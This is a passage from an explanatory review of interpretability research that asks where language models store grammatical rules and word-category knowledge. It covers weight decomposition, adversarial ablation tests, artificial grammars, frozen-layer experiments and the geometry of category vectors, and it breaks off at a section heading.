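With everything else removed, the six subcomponents do better than the intact model. An accurate explanation should also reproduce the model's uncertainty, so this is a warning sign. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the paths that favour other words. Testing with random ablations is not enough to expose this problem. When they pruned the graph using random ablations alone, it had 14 subcomponents and still failed the adversarial test.

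Part of the difference in size comes from the penalty on importance, which was 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one. A higher penalty favours a smaller graph. In the bracket example the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, but the graphs still had 14 and 158 subcomponents, so most of the gap probably comes from the adversarial search.

The number 150 is also provisional, because the harmful amounts in the table come from a search of only four steps, the same kind of search that the researchers had used to build the larger graph. The whole decomposition has a similar weakness. After a search of 20 steps, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83 (0 means no difference), and after 160 steps by 25.3. Evidently, some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruin the output.

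It is an open question how much of this robustness an explanation needs. A long enough search can combine many tiny, accidental effects that would never occur together in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that complete robustness would rule out some reasonable explanations, and they suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations researchers intend to perform. By that standard, the six subcomponents may adequately describe the main route from "princess" to "her", but they are not a full list of the weights involved.

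Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find a small circuit by removing everything else at once, and they consider it very unlikely that circuits found with learned masks would pass the test. Researchers have not run this test on the small agreement circuits in other models. Those who studied Pythia-1B changed the neurons outside their circuit in only one combination, and a search might find a worse one.

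A comparison with "The prince lost his crown." hints at how the model represents gender. Of the 150 subcomponents for "her", 95 are also important at the same position for "his". These include the ones that respond to "lost", but not the ones that carry female gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main subcomponents for "his", the model predicted "his". The masculine pronoun seems to be the default, as the singular seems to be in Pythia's agreement circuit.

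### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent has one function, changing what it writes should change only that function. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon but not to an ordinary colon or semicolon. They replaced the write direction u of one of these with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete any emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

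Like ROME, this is a rank-one change to a feedforward matrix, but the read direction v comes from the decomposition and covers a whole class of contexts. In ROME, v comes from a single subject, such as "Space Needle".

The researchers compared their manual edit with LoRA, which learns a low-rank change to the weights from examples. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately on the rest of the text. LoRA trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects in both places. In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire, the company behind most of the work, describes the manual edit's side effects as similarly low to fine-tuning's but acknowledges a gap in performance.

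Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model has a few specialised subcomponents. Grammatical rules may depend on many more. The princess example involves at least 150 subcomponents for one pronoun after one verb, and an edit to agreement would have to work for many verbs and constructions.

### Neurons or other units

Some researchers doubt that feedforward layers need such a decomposition. In October and November 2026, Cammarata and then Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic defended single neurons as readable units. Because neurons are already part of the model, finding them requires no second network.

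The two approaches overlap, because a neuron's input weights are themselves a rank-one piece of the feedforward layer's first matrix, one that writes only to that neuron. If neurons were the simplest parts, VPD could in principle return them. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their subcomponents with transcoder features and found the two about equally readable after filtering out low importance values, but they did not include the model's own neurons in the comparison. It would be informative to count how many neurons, and how many subcomponents, are needed to pass the same adversarial test for one grammatical rule in one model.

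Attention matrices have no neurons, so the case for neurons does not apply to them. Researchers usually study whole heads instead, but a head can have several functions, and one function can involve several heads. Rank-one pieces are a more natural unit for attention. For example, one such piece carries the subject's number in Pythia-1B. However, researchers found it by looking for that one function, whereas VPD has to divide up everything the layer does.

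Researchers can also study single weights. They have used a language model to write a short description of when removing a weight changes the prediction, and then checked the description on new text. This worked for 12% to 31% of the weights in transformers trained to have few connections, and for a smaller share in ordinary ones. A related approach, sparse weight decomposition, tries to split the weights into pieces with few nonzero numbers, but *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) calls that method's results hard to interpret.

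### Large weights that do nothing useful

Whatever the unit, a strong connection in the weights may play no part in the model's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, shows this in a one-layer transformer. The researchers multiplied its matrices to get a "virtual weight" for every direct connection, for example between an input token and a possible next token. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights. Because all these connections share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, the model can't set them independently, and some are by-products of others.

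One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. The model still performs well because other connections outweigh it.

The researchers measured each virtual weight's effect on the output and whether it raised or lowered the prediction error. Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the error by only 0.01, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by about 1%. The remaining description was still long. Even by a strict count, the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the original model's weights.

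A researcher who finds a large weight between a plural noun and "are" therefore has to check whether it affects predictions in real sentences. Interference also makes the adversarial test harder to interpret, because a search for harmful combinations can exploit these accidental connections.

### Larger models

VPD's results come from a model far smaller than the models people use, and the first test on larger ones was discouraging. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method. They showed a language model four text extracts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

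| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were at most barely more coherent than chance. Ignoring low importance values, which had helped Bushnaq and colleagues, did not change this. However, the developers of a rival method ran the comparison, and they applied VPD to single matrices, although Bushnaq and colleagues had designed it to divide a whole model at once. The result is evidence that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but a better-tuned version might.

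Cao and colleagues make two main changes. They connect each subcomponent to a feature of the residual stream, so that it is active only when the feature is, and they train the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final predictions. Removing selected subcomponents from the Qwen matrix affected the intended feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as strongly as removing random ones. For VPD this ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

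The improvement has a drawback for anyone interested in location. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements that the subcomponents add up to the original matrix and that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination. This leaves the weaker claim that the subcomponents approximate what the matrix does on ordinary text, rather than that they are parts of it. The method also uses 442,368 subcomponents for all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, and together they contain more than ten times as many numbers as the matrices.

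Cao and colleagues used this decomposition to recover parts of a known circuit that tracks repeated names. Removing a single pair of query and key subcomponents from one attention head in layer 8 largely suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit depends on. This tests the weights directly, but it concerns names rather than a grammatical rule.

Neither study decomposed all the matrices of a model with billions of weights, so it is unknown whether such a model also needs only a small share of its subcomponents at each token. Neither study traced subject-verb agreement, even in a small model, so it is also unknown whether a decomposition would identify the same attention head and neurons that patching found in Pythia-1B or split the rule among many more parts.

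## Training models under controlled conditions

Most of the models discussed so far learned from ordinary text, for which nobody has a complete set of rules. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training. They can write the grammar themselves, keep some weights fixed, or compare copies of a model saved before and after it learned a rule.

### A grammar with known rules

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or further symbols. This one has three rules:

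1. Sentence → Subject "bark"
2. Subject → "dogs"
3. Subject → "dogs that" Subject "chase"

To make a sentence, one starts with the symbol Sentence and applies rules until only words are left. Rules 1 and 2 give "dogs bark". Using rule 3 once gives "dogs that dogs chase bark", and using it twice gives "dogs that dogs that dogs chase chase bark". The grammar is context-free because a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the surrounding words.

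Suppose the grammar uses rule 2 for 70% of subjects and rule 3 for 30%. After "dogs that dogs", the next word should then be "chase" 70% of the time and "that" 30% of the time. A researcher can compare a model's predictions with these exact probabilities, which makes the test stricter than any test in English. The researcher also knows the correct tree for every sentence, can generate as many new sentences as needed, and can leave out the cues from meaning that complicate tests in natural language.

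Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on seven artificial grammars. The harder grammars have only three tokens, and their strings are typically 200 to 350 tokens long. They generate each string in six rounds, each of which replaces every symbol with two or three symbols from the level below. The same few tokens can come from many symbols, so a reader can't parse a string piece by piece from left to right. The models still correctly completed most string openings that they hadn't seen in training.

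To see what the models had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer to identify the symbols above each token in the tree. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the level, for a GPT-2 with a newer way of representing positions, and 45% to 71% of the time for a network with random weights. A phrase's label was readable at its last token, since a left-to-right model often can't identify a phrase before it is complete. For the largest phrases, the probes were less accurate on a BERT-like model (78%) than on the GPT-2 version (94%). This is a reason for caution about the many probing studies that rely on BERT.

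### Attention that resembles a parsing algorithm

The textbook method for parsing such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers to reuse in larger ones. Suppose the grammar has the rule a → b c. If a phrase of type b ends at position k, and a phrase of type c runs from k + 1 to j, together they form a phrase of type a. To identify that phrase at position j, the algorithm has to look up the answer stored at position k, where the phrase of type b ended.

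Attention in the trained models partly matched these lookups. It depended mainly on the distance between tokens, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance. The remaining attention was strongest from the last token of one phrase to the last token of a neighbouring phrase. The researchers conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, though they can't say which of its many versions.

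That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from probes and attention patterns, not interventions. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison models also casts doubt on it by showing that attention to phrase ends is not the only way to encode these phrases. Each of the model's attention heads averaged over a fixed number of preceding tokens, between 1 and 255 depending on the head, so its attention could not follow phrase boundaries. Probes still recovered the symbols about as well from this model (93% to 100%). Its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than those of the original GPT-2 design (a KL divergence of 0.0011 per token against 0.0046), although two newer designs did better still. In a later version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention surprisingly effective.

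In a further experiment, each of the grammar's three lowest symbols stood for a class of words, much as "noun" does, and the vocabulary had 300 words. After training, words of the same class had similar token vectors. Token vectors are weights, so this model stores the word classes at least partly in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

### Learning the parts of a grammar

A grammar can contain smaller grammars. In the example with the dogs, rules 2 and 3 form a subgrammar that produces subjects. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) measure a model's error on a grammar as its KL divergence from the true probabilities. They prove that this error is the sum of the model's errors on the subgrammars and on any fixed strings between them. If every sentence consists of three phrases from different subgrammars, and the model's errors on these are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02,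 its total error is 0.10.

In one set of experiments, small transformers improved on all the subgrammars in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first. An earlier study had found distinct stages of learning, but its grammars had no recursion and its models predicted only the last token.

The theorem holds for any model that predicts one token after another, however that model uses its weights, so it does not show that a model has separate weights for each subgrammar. When Schulz and colleagues trained models on one subgrammar first, the final activations reflected the grammar's parts more clearly, but only very small models also performed better. Two models with similar scores can therefore represent the same grammar differently.

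### Two rules in the same model

The training data can also fit more than one rule. To form a question, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" They give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

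Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers with 12 to 25 million weights on data that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule is right. They compared five ways of training on five tasks. Only ordinary language modelling, where the model has to predict every token, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Across five runs, these models chose the right auxiliary in English questions about 75% of the time on average, and some runs reached 100%. Most models that had to predict only the answer did much worse, perhaps because learning phrase structure helps a model predict whole sentences.

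The variety of the sentences also mattered. For subject-verb agreement, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars that follow each rule and scored each grammar by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data. Scores closer to zero are better. There were two sets of training data with 50,000 sentences each, one with 12 sentence patterns and the other with 120.

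| Grammar | 12 patterns | 120 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rule | −203 | −1,006 |
| Linear rule | −220 | −1,235 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −172 | −2,355 |
| List of memorised patterns | −311 | −5,141 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical one. The transformers trained on this set almost always chose the hierarchically correct main verb. With 12 patterns, neither grammar has the best score, and the transformers' choices favored neither rule. These results match the theory, but two datasets can establish only a correlation.

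Ahuja and colleagues also looked for both rules inside a single model. They added a switch to turn each of the question-forming model's 48 attention heads on or off, then trained the switches while keeping the weights fixed. After 15,000 of 300,000 training steps, the full model followed the hierarchical rule in 30% of the test sentences. With one selection of heads it did so in 100%, and with another in 0%, although it still handled the ordinary sentences perfectly. Both kinds of selection could still be found for most of the training, even as the full model moved toward the hierarchical rule.

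A search like this can create the behaviour it is meant to detect, especially as the researchers used 100 of the test sentences to train the switches. But the same search failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find the linear rule, even with 128 different settings, after the researchers supplemented the 100,000 training examples with 10,000 sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule. The linear rule therefore seems to depend on ambiguous training data.

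The switches affected only attention heads, so both selections use the same feedforward weights. Finding a head that supports the hierarchical rule would not show that the model has only that rule, or that the rule is in that head alone.

### When syntax-selective units appear

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, trained versions of the smallest GPT-2 on up to about two billion tokens of natural text and saved copies along the way. For each BLiMP pair, they subtracted the activations for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one, after averaging over the tokens. They then computed a syntactic sensitivity index for each layer and phenomenon:

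index = average similarity to differences from the same phenomenon − average similarity to differences from other phenomena

The index is high if, for example, all errors in determiner-noun agreement change the activations in much the same direction and other errors change them in different directions. It was close to zero for the first 2 million tokens and then rose gradually. Models with different random seeds differed most between 2 and 16 million tokens, within the first 1% of training, and had similar values after that. Duan and colleagues compare this early phase to the critical period in which children learn language easily. The comparison is loose, because they did not test whether a model trained without grammatical text during this phase could catch up later.

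Of the phenomena studied, ellipsis ("She can play the violin, and he can too") became distinct first, in the lower layers. Determiner-noun agreement became distinct later and was clearest in the upper layers, where other researchers have also found units for agreement.

The final pattern across layers was nearly the same for different seeds, with a correlation of 0.98. But when Duan and colleagues selected the most sensitive units in two models, only 1.49% of them were the same. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so even two models that compute exactly the same thing could have almost no overlap. The low overlap therefore does not show, as Duan and colleagues conclude, that the models reach similar abilities through different circuits. A fair comparison would first match units that behave similarly.

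Setting the selected units in GPT-2 to zero raised perplexity on grammatical sentences by 631 points, while removing random units had almost no effect. That increase is too large to attribute to grammar alone, as was the increase when researchers removed weights from LLaMA-2. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B kept shrinking long after the model had learned agreement, so components can keep changing even when the pattern across layers stabilizes early.

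### Feedforward layers 65%, attention 35%

In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured how much each type of layer contributes to syntax. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to perform ten sentence transformations. One turns "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist", and another turns "It seems that John is honest" into "John seems to be honest".

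They then set the output of one attention head or one whole feedforward layer to zero at a time and measured how much the probability of the right next token fell:

contribution of c = P(right token) − P(right token when c is zero)

Feedforward layers accounted for 65% of the total contribution across the network, and attention accounted for 35%. The last third of the network accounted for 38% of the total.

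There are several reasons not to read the percentages as a division of the model's syntactic knowledge. First, contributions measured one at a time can't simply be added together. As with patching, the sum understates the contribution of heads that carry the same information, because when one is removed, the other can stand in for it. A feedforward layer is removed as a whole, so no other part of the layer can compensate. This could make attention look less important than it is.

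The comparison is also uneven in size, because feedforward layers have about 80% of the weights in each block of Llama 3 8B. By this measure, attention contributed more per weight. Setting a whole layer to zero can also disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to syntax. Chen, Miller and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on a non-syntactic task, where the split might be 65 to 35 too. They also do not say how they counted components whose removal made the right token more likely.

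The ratio therefore measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to removing each type of component. It can't be used to locate a rule, because a rule may need both types, as agreement does in Pythia-1B. It is also unclear how general the fine-tuned model's rules were, since at most 8.5% of its answers were exactly right when it had to combine two transformations in a way it had not seen in training.

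### Preventing one part from learning

Another way to separate the two types of layer is to freeze one of them before training. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard transformer with three variants. The first froze the feedforward weights at their random initial values. The second did the same with the query and key matrices (Q and K), which determine where attention goes. The third used a random attention pattern that was the same for every input.

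The table shows how well each model retrieved an item from earlier in its input and how well it memorised about 262,000 random pairs. The last column is the logarithm of perplexity on educational web text, where lower is better. Dong and colleagues do not report this value for frozen feedforward layers.

| Model | Retrieval | Memorisation | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 3.05 |
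| Frozen feedforward layers | 100% | 19% | – |
| Frozen Q and K | 97% | 69% | 3.16 |
| Fixed random attention pattern | 11% | 67% | 4.08 |

Feedforward layers matter most for memorisation and attention for retrieval, but freezing Q and K also reduced memorisation, by more than the small loss of trainable weights would explain. Freezing the feedforward layers removed half of the trainable weights, which partly explains that model's low score, but the model also stored fewer bits per trainable weight (1.13, compared with 2.98 in the standard model).

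The model with frozen Q and K predicts text surprisingly well. Attention scores also depend on the vectors that Q and K multiply. Training can still adjust the token vectors and earlier layers so that they put information in directions the random matrices already pick up. Dong and colleagues prove that even one layer of this kind, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function from a text to predictions that depend only on earlier tokens.

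This complicates the search for the weights that select the subject in "The keys to the cabinet". In an ordinary model, researchers would look at the Q and K weights of the agreement head. In the frozen model, the learned part of that choice would have to be elsewhere, although the attention patterns could look much the same. Dong and colleagues did not test grammar, so it is unknown how well their models handle agreement. A model with a fixed attention pattern should have difficulty with it, because the subject can be at any distance from the verb.

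### Word associations in feedforward layers

Some predictions that look grammatical may need no rule. After "to" or "in", the word "the" is often a good guess whatever came before. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied where a two-layer transformer stores such associations. In their artificial text, a trigger token was followed half of the time by a token that varied from one text to the next, and half of the time by a generic token that was the same in every text. The varying token stands for information the model has to find in the context, and the generic token stands for a word like "the".

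The trained model predicted the generic token about half the time, as it should. When the researchers removed the second feedforward layer, the model gave the token from the context a probability of about 98%. That layer therefore stored the association, while attention found the token in the context. The model learned the association first.

Replacing feedforward weights in Pythia-1B with a simpler, low-rank approximation had a similar effect. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 49.9% to 2.7%, and that of "Spain" rose from 7.9% to 30.0%. This is only one example, and because "the" is both grammatical and common after "in", it does not show whether the change affected a grammatical rule or a frequent word pair.

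Such associations can also form outside feedforward layers. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a model without these layers, the association appeared in a rank-one part of the attention layer's value matrix. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the association usually forms in feedforward layers because they learn it faster. As with the frozen Q and K, training seems to favour the usual location without requiring it.

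### Grafting new weights into an old model

Fine-tuning offers another kind of control because researchers can compare the same model with and without the new knowledge. In weight grafting, the original model processes a text but uses the fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens. Grafting keeps the incoming activations and changes only what the model does with them next, so it tests particular weights more directly than activation patching, which replaces the result of everything the model has computed up to some point.

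Researchers fine-tuned models on facts about which actors appeared together in a film. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. In some cases, one of these positions was enough. At the last token, two models needed mainly the fine-tuned feedforward layers and the attention output matrix O.

The same method could show where a model stores a new grammatical rule. A researcher could fine-tune a model to add the invented ending "-ka" to verbs after plural subjects. They would also fine-tune a second model on the same words and endings, but with the endings assigned at random, so that both models would be equally familiar with "-ka" but only the first would learn the rule. The researcher would then graft weights from the first model into the second and test it on nouns that were not in the training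 sentences.

If the fine-tuned feedforward weights just before the verb were enough to produce the new rule, the model would probably be using its existing plural signal and have learned only a new way to express it. If new weights were also needed at the subject, fine-tuning would have changed how the model marks the noun. Grafting everything except a given set of weights would show whether that set is necessary. The result would apply only to the new rule, since a model that learns agreement from scratch has no plural signal to reuse. The original and fine-tuned weights must also remain compatible, which is more likely after brief fine-tuning than after long training.

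### From small models to large ones

An artificial grammar can be harder to learn than one based on English. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 weights could learn a context-free grammar derived from the Penn Treebank quite accurately, whereas their hardest artificial grammar needed a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. English is difficult in other ways, because its words have meanings and typical neighbours, which a model can mix with grammar, as BERT's plural neuron did. A model trained on three meaningless tokens can't have this kind of mixture.

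Real text also contains mistakes. When Allen-Zhu and Li corrupted the beginning of a string, models trained on flawless data completed it correctly about 30% of the time, compared with 60% to 82% for models trained on data with errors. Models trained on flawless data may therefore develop different mechanisms from models trained on internet text.

Small experiments are most useful for showing what is possible. The frozen models show that a transformer can predict text well without trained Q and K, so knowledge of grammar and composed concepts doesn't have to be stored there. They can't show where an ordinary large model stores it. Findings about individual heads and neurons are the least likely to carry over to large models, because even copies of the same model trained with different random seeds can use different heads for grammatical agreement.

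Small models trained under controlled conditions can also suggest what to look for in larger ones. Pythia-1B makes agreement errors when the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject, as expected if a linear rule, under which the verb agrees with the nearest noun, survived alongside the hierarchical one. In the small models, the linear rule was undetectable once about 9% of the training examples contradicted it. Sentences that contradict it are much less common in English, so the rule might persist in Pythia. Researchers could test this by training switches that turn Pythia's attention heads on or off and checking whether some selection of heads makes the verb agree with the nearest noun.

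## From a word to its attributes: how "tiger" leads to "cat" and "striped"

To continue "A tiger is a kind of" with "cat", a model needs weights that link "tiger" to "cat", a word that is not in the text. These weights could be in three places. The token vector for "tiger" could already point partly in a "cat" direction, early feedforward layers could add this information at "tiger", or an attention head could turn "tiger" into "cat" while carrying information from "tiger" to the end of the sentence. No study seems to have traced the tiger example. The closest evidence comes from experiments on facts about people and companies, and from work on how models represent categories such as "mammal".

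### Three steps from a subject to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined all three places in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly (here with "Apple").

The researchers first tested when information reaches the last position by zeroing its attention to certain earlier words in a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject had its largest effect in later layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

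By that stage, the vector at the subject's last token has changed a lot. The researchers multiplied it by the output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and, ignoring common words, counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, close to 50% did. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The original token vectors scored much lower, and even the best token in each name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

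Most of the increase comes from early feedforward layers. Setting ten consecutive feedforward layers to zero at the subject lowered the share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. But this measure counts any associated word, so for "tiger", "zoo" would count as much as "striped". Many of the subjects were also names split into pieces that mean little alone, such as "Piet-ro Men-nea". A common word with its own token may need less enrichment.

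The last step is to extract the right attribute. The researchers counted an extraction whenever the output of one attention layer at the last position, taken alone, gave the model's answer the highest score. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for feedforward layers. They then blocked attention from the last position again:

| Positions blocked | Prompts with an extraction by attention |
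|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% |
| All outside the subject | 31.5% |
| The subject | 30.2% |

The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute. Giving the attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer reduced extractions by up to half, which shows that attention also depends on the enrichment.

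An attention head can also contain part of the link in its own weights. If e is the vector of a subject token and E is the table of all token vectors, then

e V O Eᵀ

gives the score that the head would add to every word if it read that token directly. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among its ten highest-scoring words. This is an approximation, since real heads read vectors that earlier layers have changed. Still, it suggests that the path from "tiger" to "cat" could involve all three places.

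### A lookup table without readable steps

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind project, investigated how early feedforward layers do this enrichment. It studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays, using prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Attention layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at its last token, feedforward layers 2 to 6 add the sport, and later attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. After layer 6, a linear probe can read the sport from the vector at "Jordan".

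The researchers then looked for steps they could interpret within layers 2 to 6. They tested the hypothesis that certain neurons respond only to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and add everything the model has learned about the player at once. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The researchers replaced neurons' activations one at a time and found that a neuron's effect on one fact had little correlation with its effect on others.

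A second hypothesis was that the first of these layers assign each name an arbitrary code, which the later layers convert into a sport. If so, a probe should be unable to identify the sport until the coding is finished, but the probe's accuracy rose throughout the supposed coding layers. Nanda and colleagues rejected the strong form of both hypotheses, though they think each may be partly true.

They concluded that these layers are best treated as a lookup table that extends the token table to names made of several tokens. Nothing in the name "Tim Duncan" indicates basketball, so the model has to memorise the sport. There may be no meaningful intermediate step to find, though they could not rule one out.

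Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, showed that a feedforward layer can work in this way. They constructed layers, without training, that convert given input vectors into given output vectors. A one-layer transformer that used a constructed layer recalled more than 99% of the facts in an artificial task. In another test, with trained feedforward layers, swapping in a layer with different facts immediately changed the model's answers. But to make the transformer rely on the feedforward layer, they had to remove the residual connections and fix the attention matrices V and O, which could otherwise have stored facts too. An ordinary model may divide the work between attention and feedforward layers differently.

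An animal's category is also less arbitrary than an athlete's sport. Once a model represents a tiger as a cat, it can predict that the tiger has fur and claws and eats meat, but it needs separate information to predict the stripes. Nanda and colleagues say that recall with a richer or more hierarchical structure may not work like their example.

### Categories at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied this structure in the output matrix, which has one vector for each word the model can predict. They began with a requirement. If a vector a stands for "animal", adding it to the model's final vector should make all animal words more probable without favouring one animal over another. Adding a changes the score of each word by the dot product of a with that word's output vector γ. For "tiger"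 and "eagle" to keep the same relative probability, the two changes have to be equal:

a · γ(tiger) = a · γ(eagle), so a · (γ(tiger) − γ(eagle)) = 0

The animal vector is therefore at right angles to the difference between two animals. Park and colleagues prove similar results for whole categories, after rescaling the space so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions. The vector for "cat" then splits into parts that are all at right angles to one another:

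cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

For example, "animal" could be (3, 0, 0), "mammal" (3, 2, 0) and "cat" (3, 2, 1). The first number is the same for all three, and each narrower category adds a nonzero value in a new direction.

They tested this on 593 noun categories in Gemma 2B, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. As predicted, a category's vector was nearly perpendicular to what its subcategory adds. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" multiplied the probability of animal words relative to plant words by about 170, but on average it hardly changed the probability of mammal words relative to reptile words. The paper uses tigers only as an illustration.

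*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles occur almost everywhere. The same method also produced right angles for emotions and for lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin". Even "joy" and "sadness" were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two random vectors are nearly at right angles.

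The conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that partly answer this. Assigning the output vectors to random words preserved the right angles at first, because every word used to estimate "mammal" was also used to estimate "animal". When the researchers estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, the right angles disappeared for the randomly assigned vectors but remained for the real ones. So the structure does reflect meaning, but a right angle alone is weak evidence of that.

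It may also have a simpler source than a mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their measure for two words is roughly

log [ P(both words) / (P(first) × P(second)) ]

which is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts. In one WordNet tree of organisms, each additional step between two words reduced the fitted value to about 29% of what it was before. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, chooses vectors whose dot products approximate these values.

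Nava and Wyart proved that the main directions of such vectors first separate large groups, such as plants from animals, and then smaller ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma 2B's output vectors showed the same pattern across many WordNet trees. Vectors calculated from the co-occurrence formula also approximately passed Park and colleagues' right-angle test.

This supports the first of the three possible locations. Gemma uses the same table of vectors for its input and output, so some information about categories is already in the token vector for "tiger". But words that occur together may be related in many ways, and similar vectors alone don't encode that a tiger is a kind of cat and not the reverse.

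### Properties and categories inside the model

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that models represent a property, such as "striped", as a direction with a threshold, and a category as the region above the thresholds for several properties. A bird of prey, for example, would be in the region above the thresholds for both "flies" and "hunts".

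Xiong trained a direction for each property using the final-layer vectors of animal names and tested whether it identified the animals with that property. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained directions had an F1 score (which penalises both false matches and missed ones) of 82.5, compared with 63.7 for a simpler method and 45.3 for random directions. GPT-4o supplied the properties and the correct answers. The 20 most common properties concern behaviour, diet and habitat, not appearance.

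Combining the profiles of "cat" and "lion" gave a list that included "tiger", "panther" and "leopard". The method seems to have found similar animals rather than the intersection Xiong describes, since almost nothing is both a domestic cat and a lion. These results come from the final layer, after every place where the model could store the properties, so they show how the model organises properties but not which weights supply them.

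Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined earlier layers. They fitted a linear map to approximate how the model computes a category's vector in a later layer from an item's vector, and used the map to find a direction for each category. They tested these directions on branches of the hierarchy that they had not used to fit the map. They also intervened on the model, subtracting the old category's direction and adding the new one's to try to change its answer. The table gives the results for organisms.

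| Model | Right category read from the vector | Answer changed to the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the category can be read accurately from the directions, but changing the vector along them has little effect on the answer. Similarly, syntax probes can succeed without predicting how well a model handles grammar. In the Llama models, changing the vector along these directions often does change the answer. Across all five subjects tested, this worked 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. The researchers changed the vector in every layer, so the test shows that the direction affects the answer but not where the model first computes that direction.

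### One link or several

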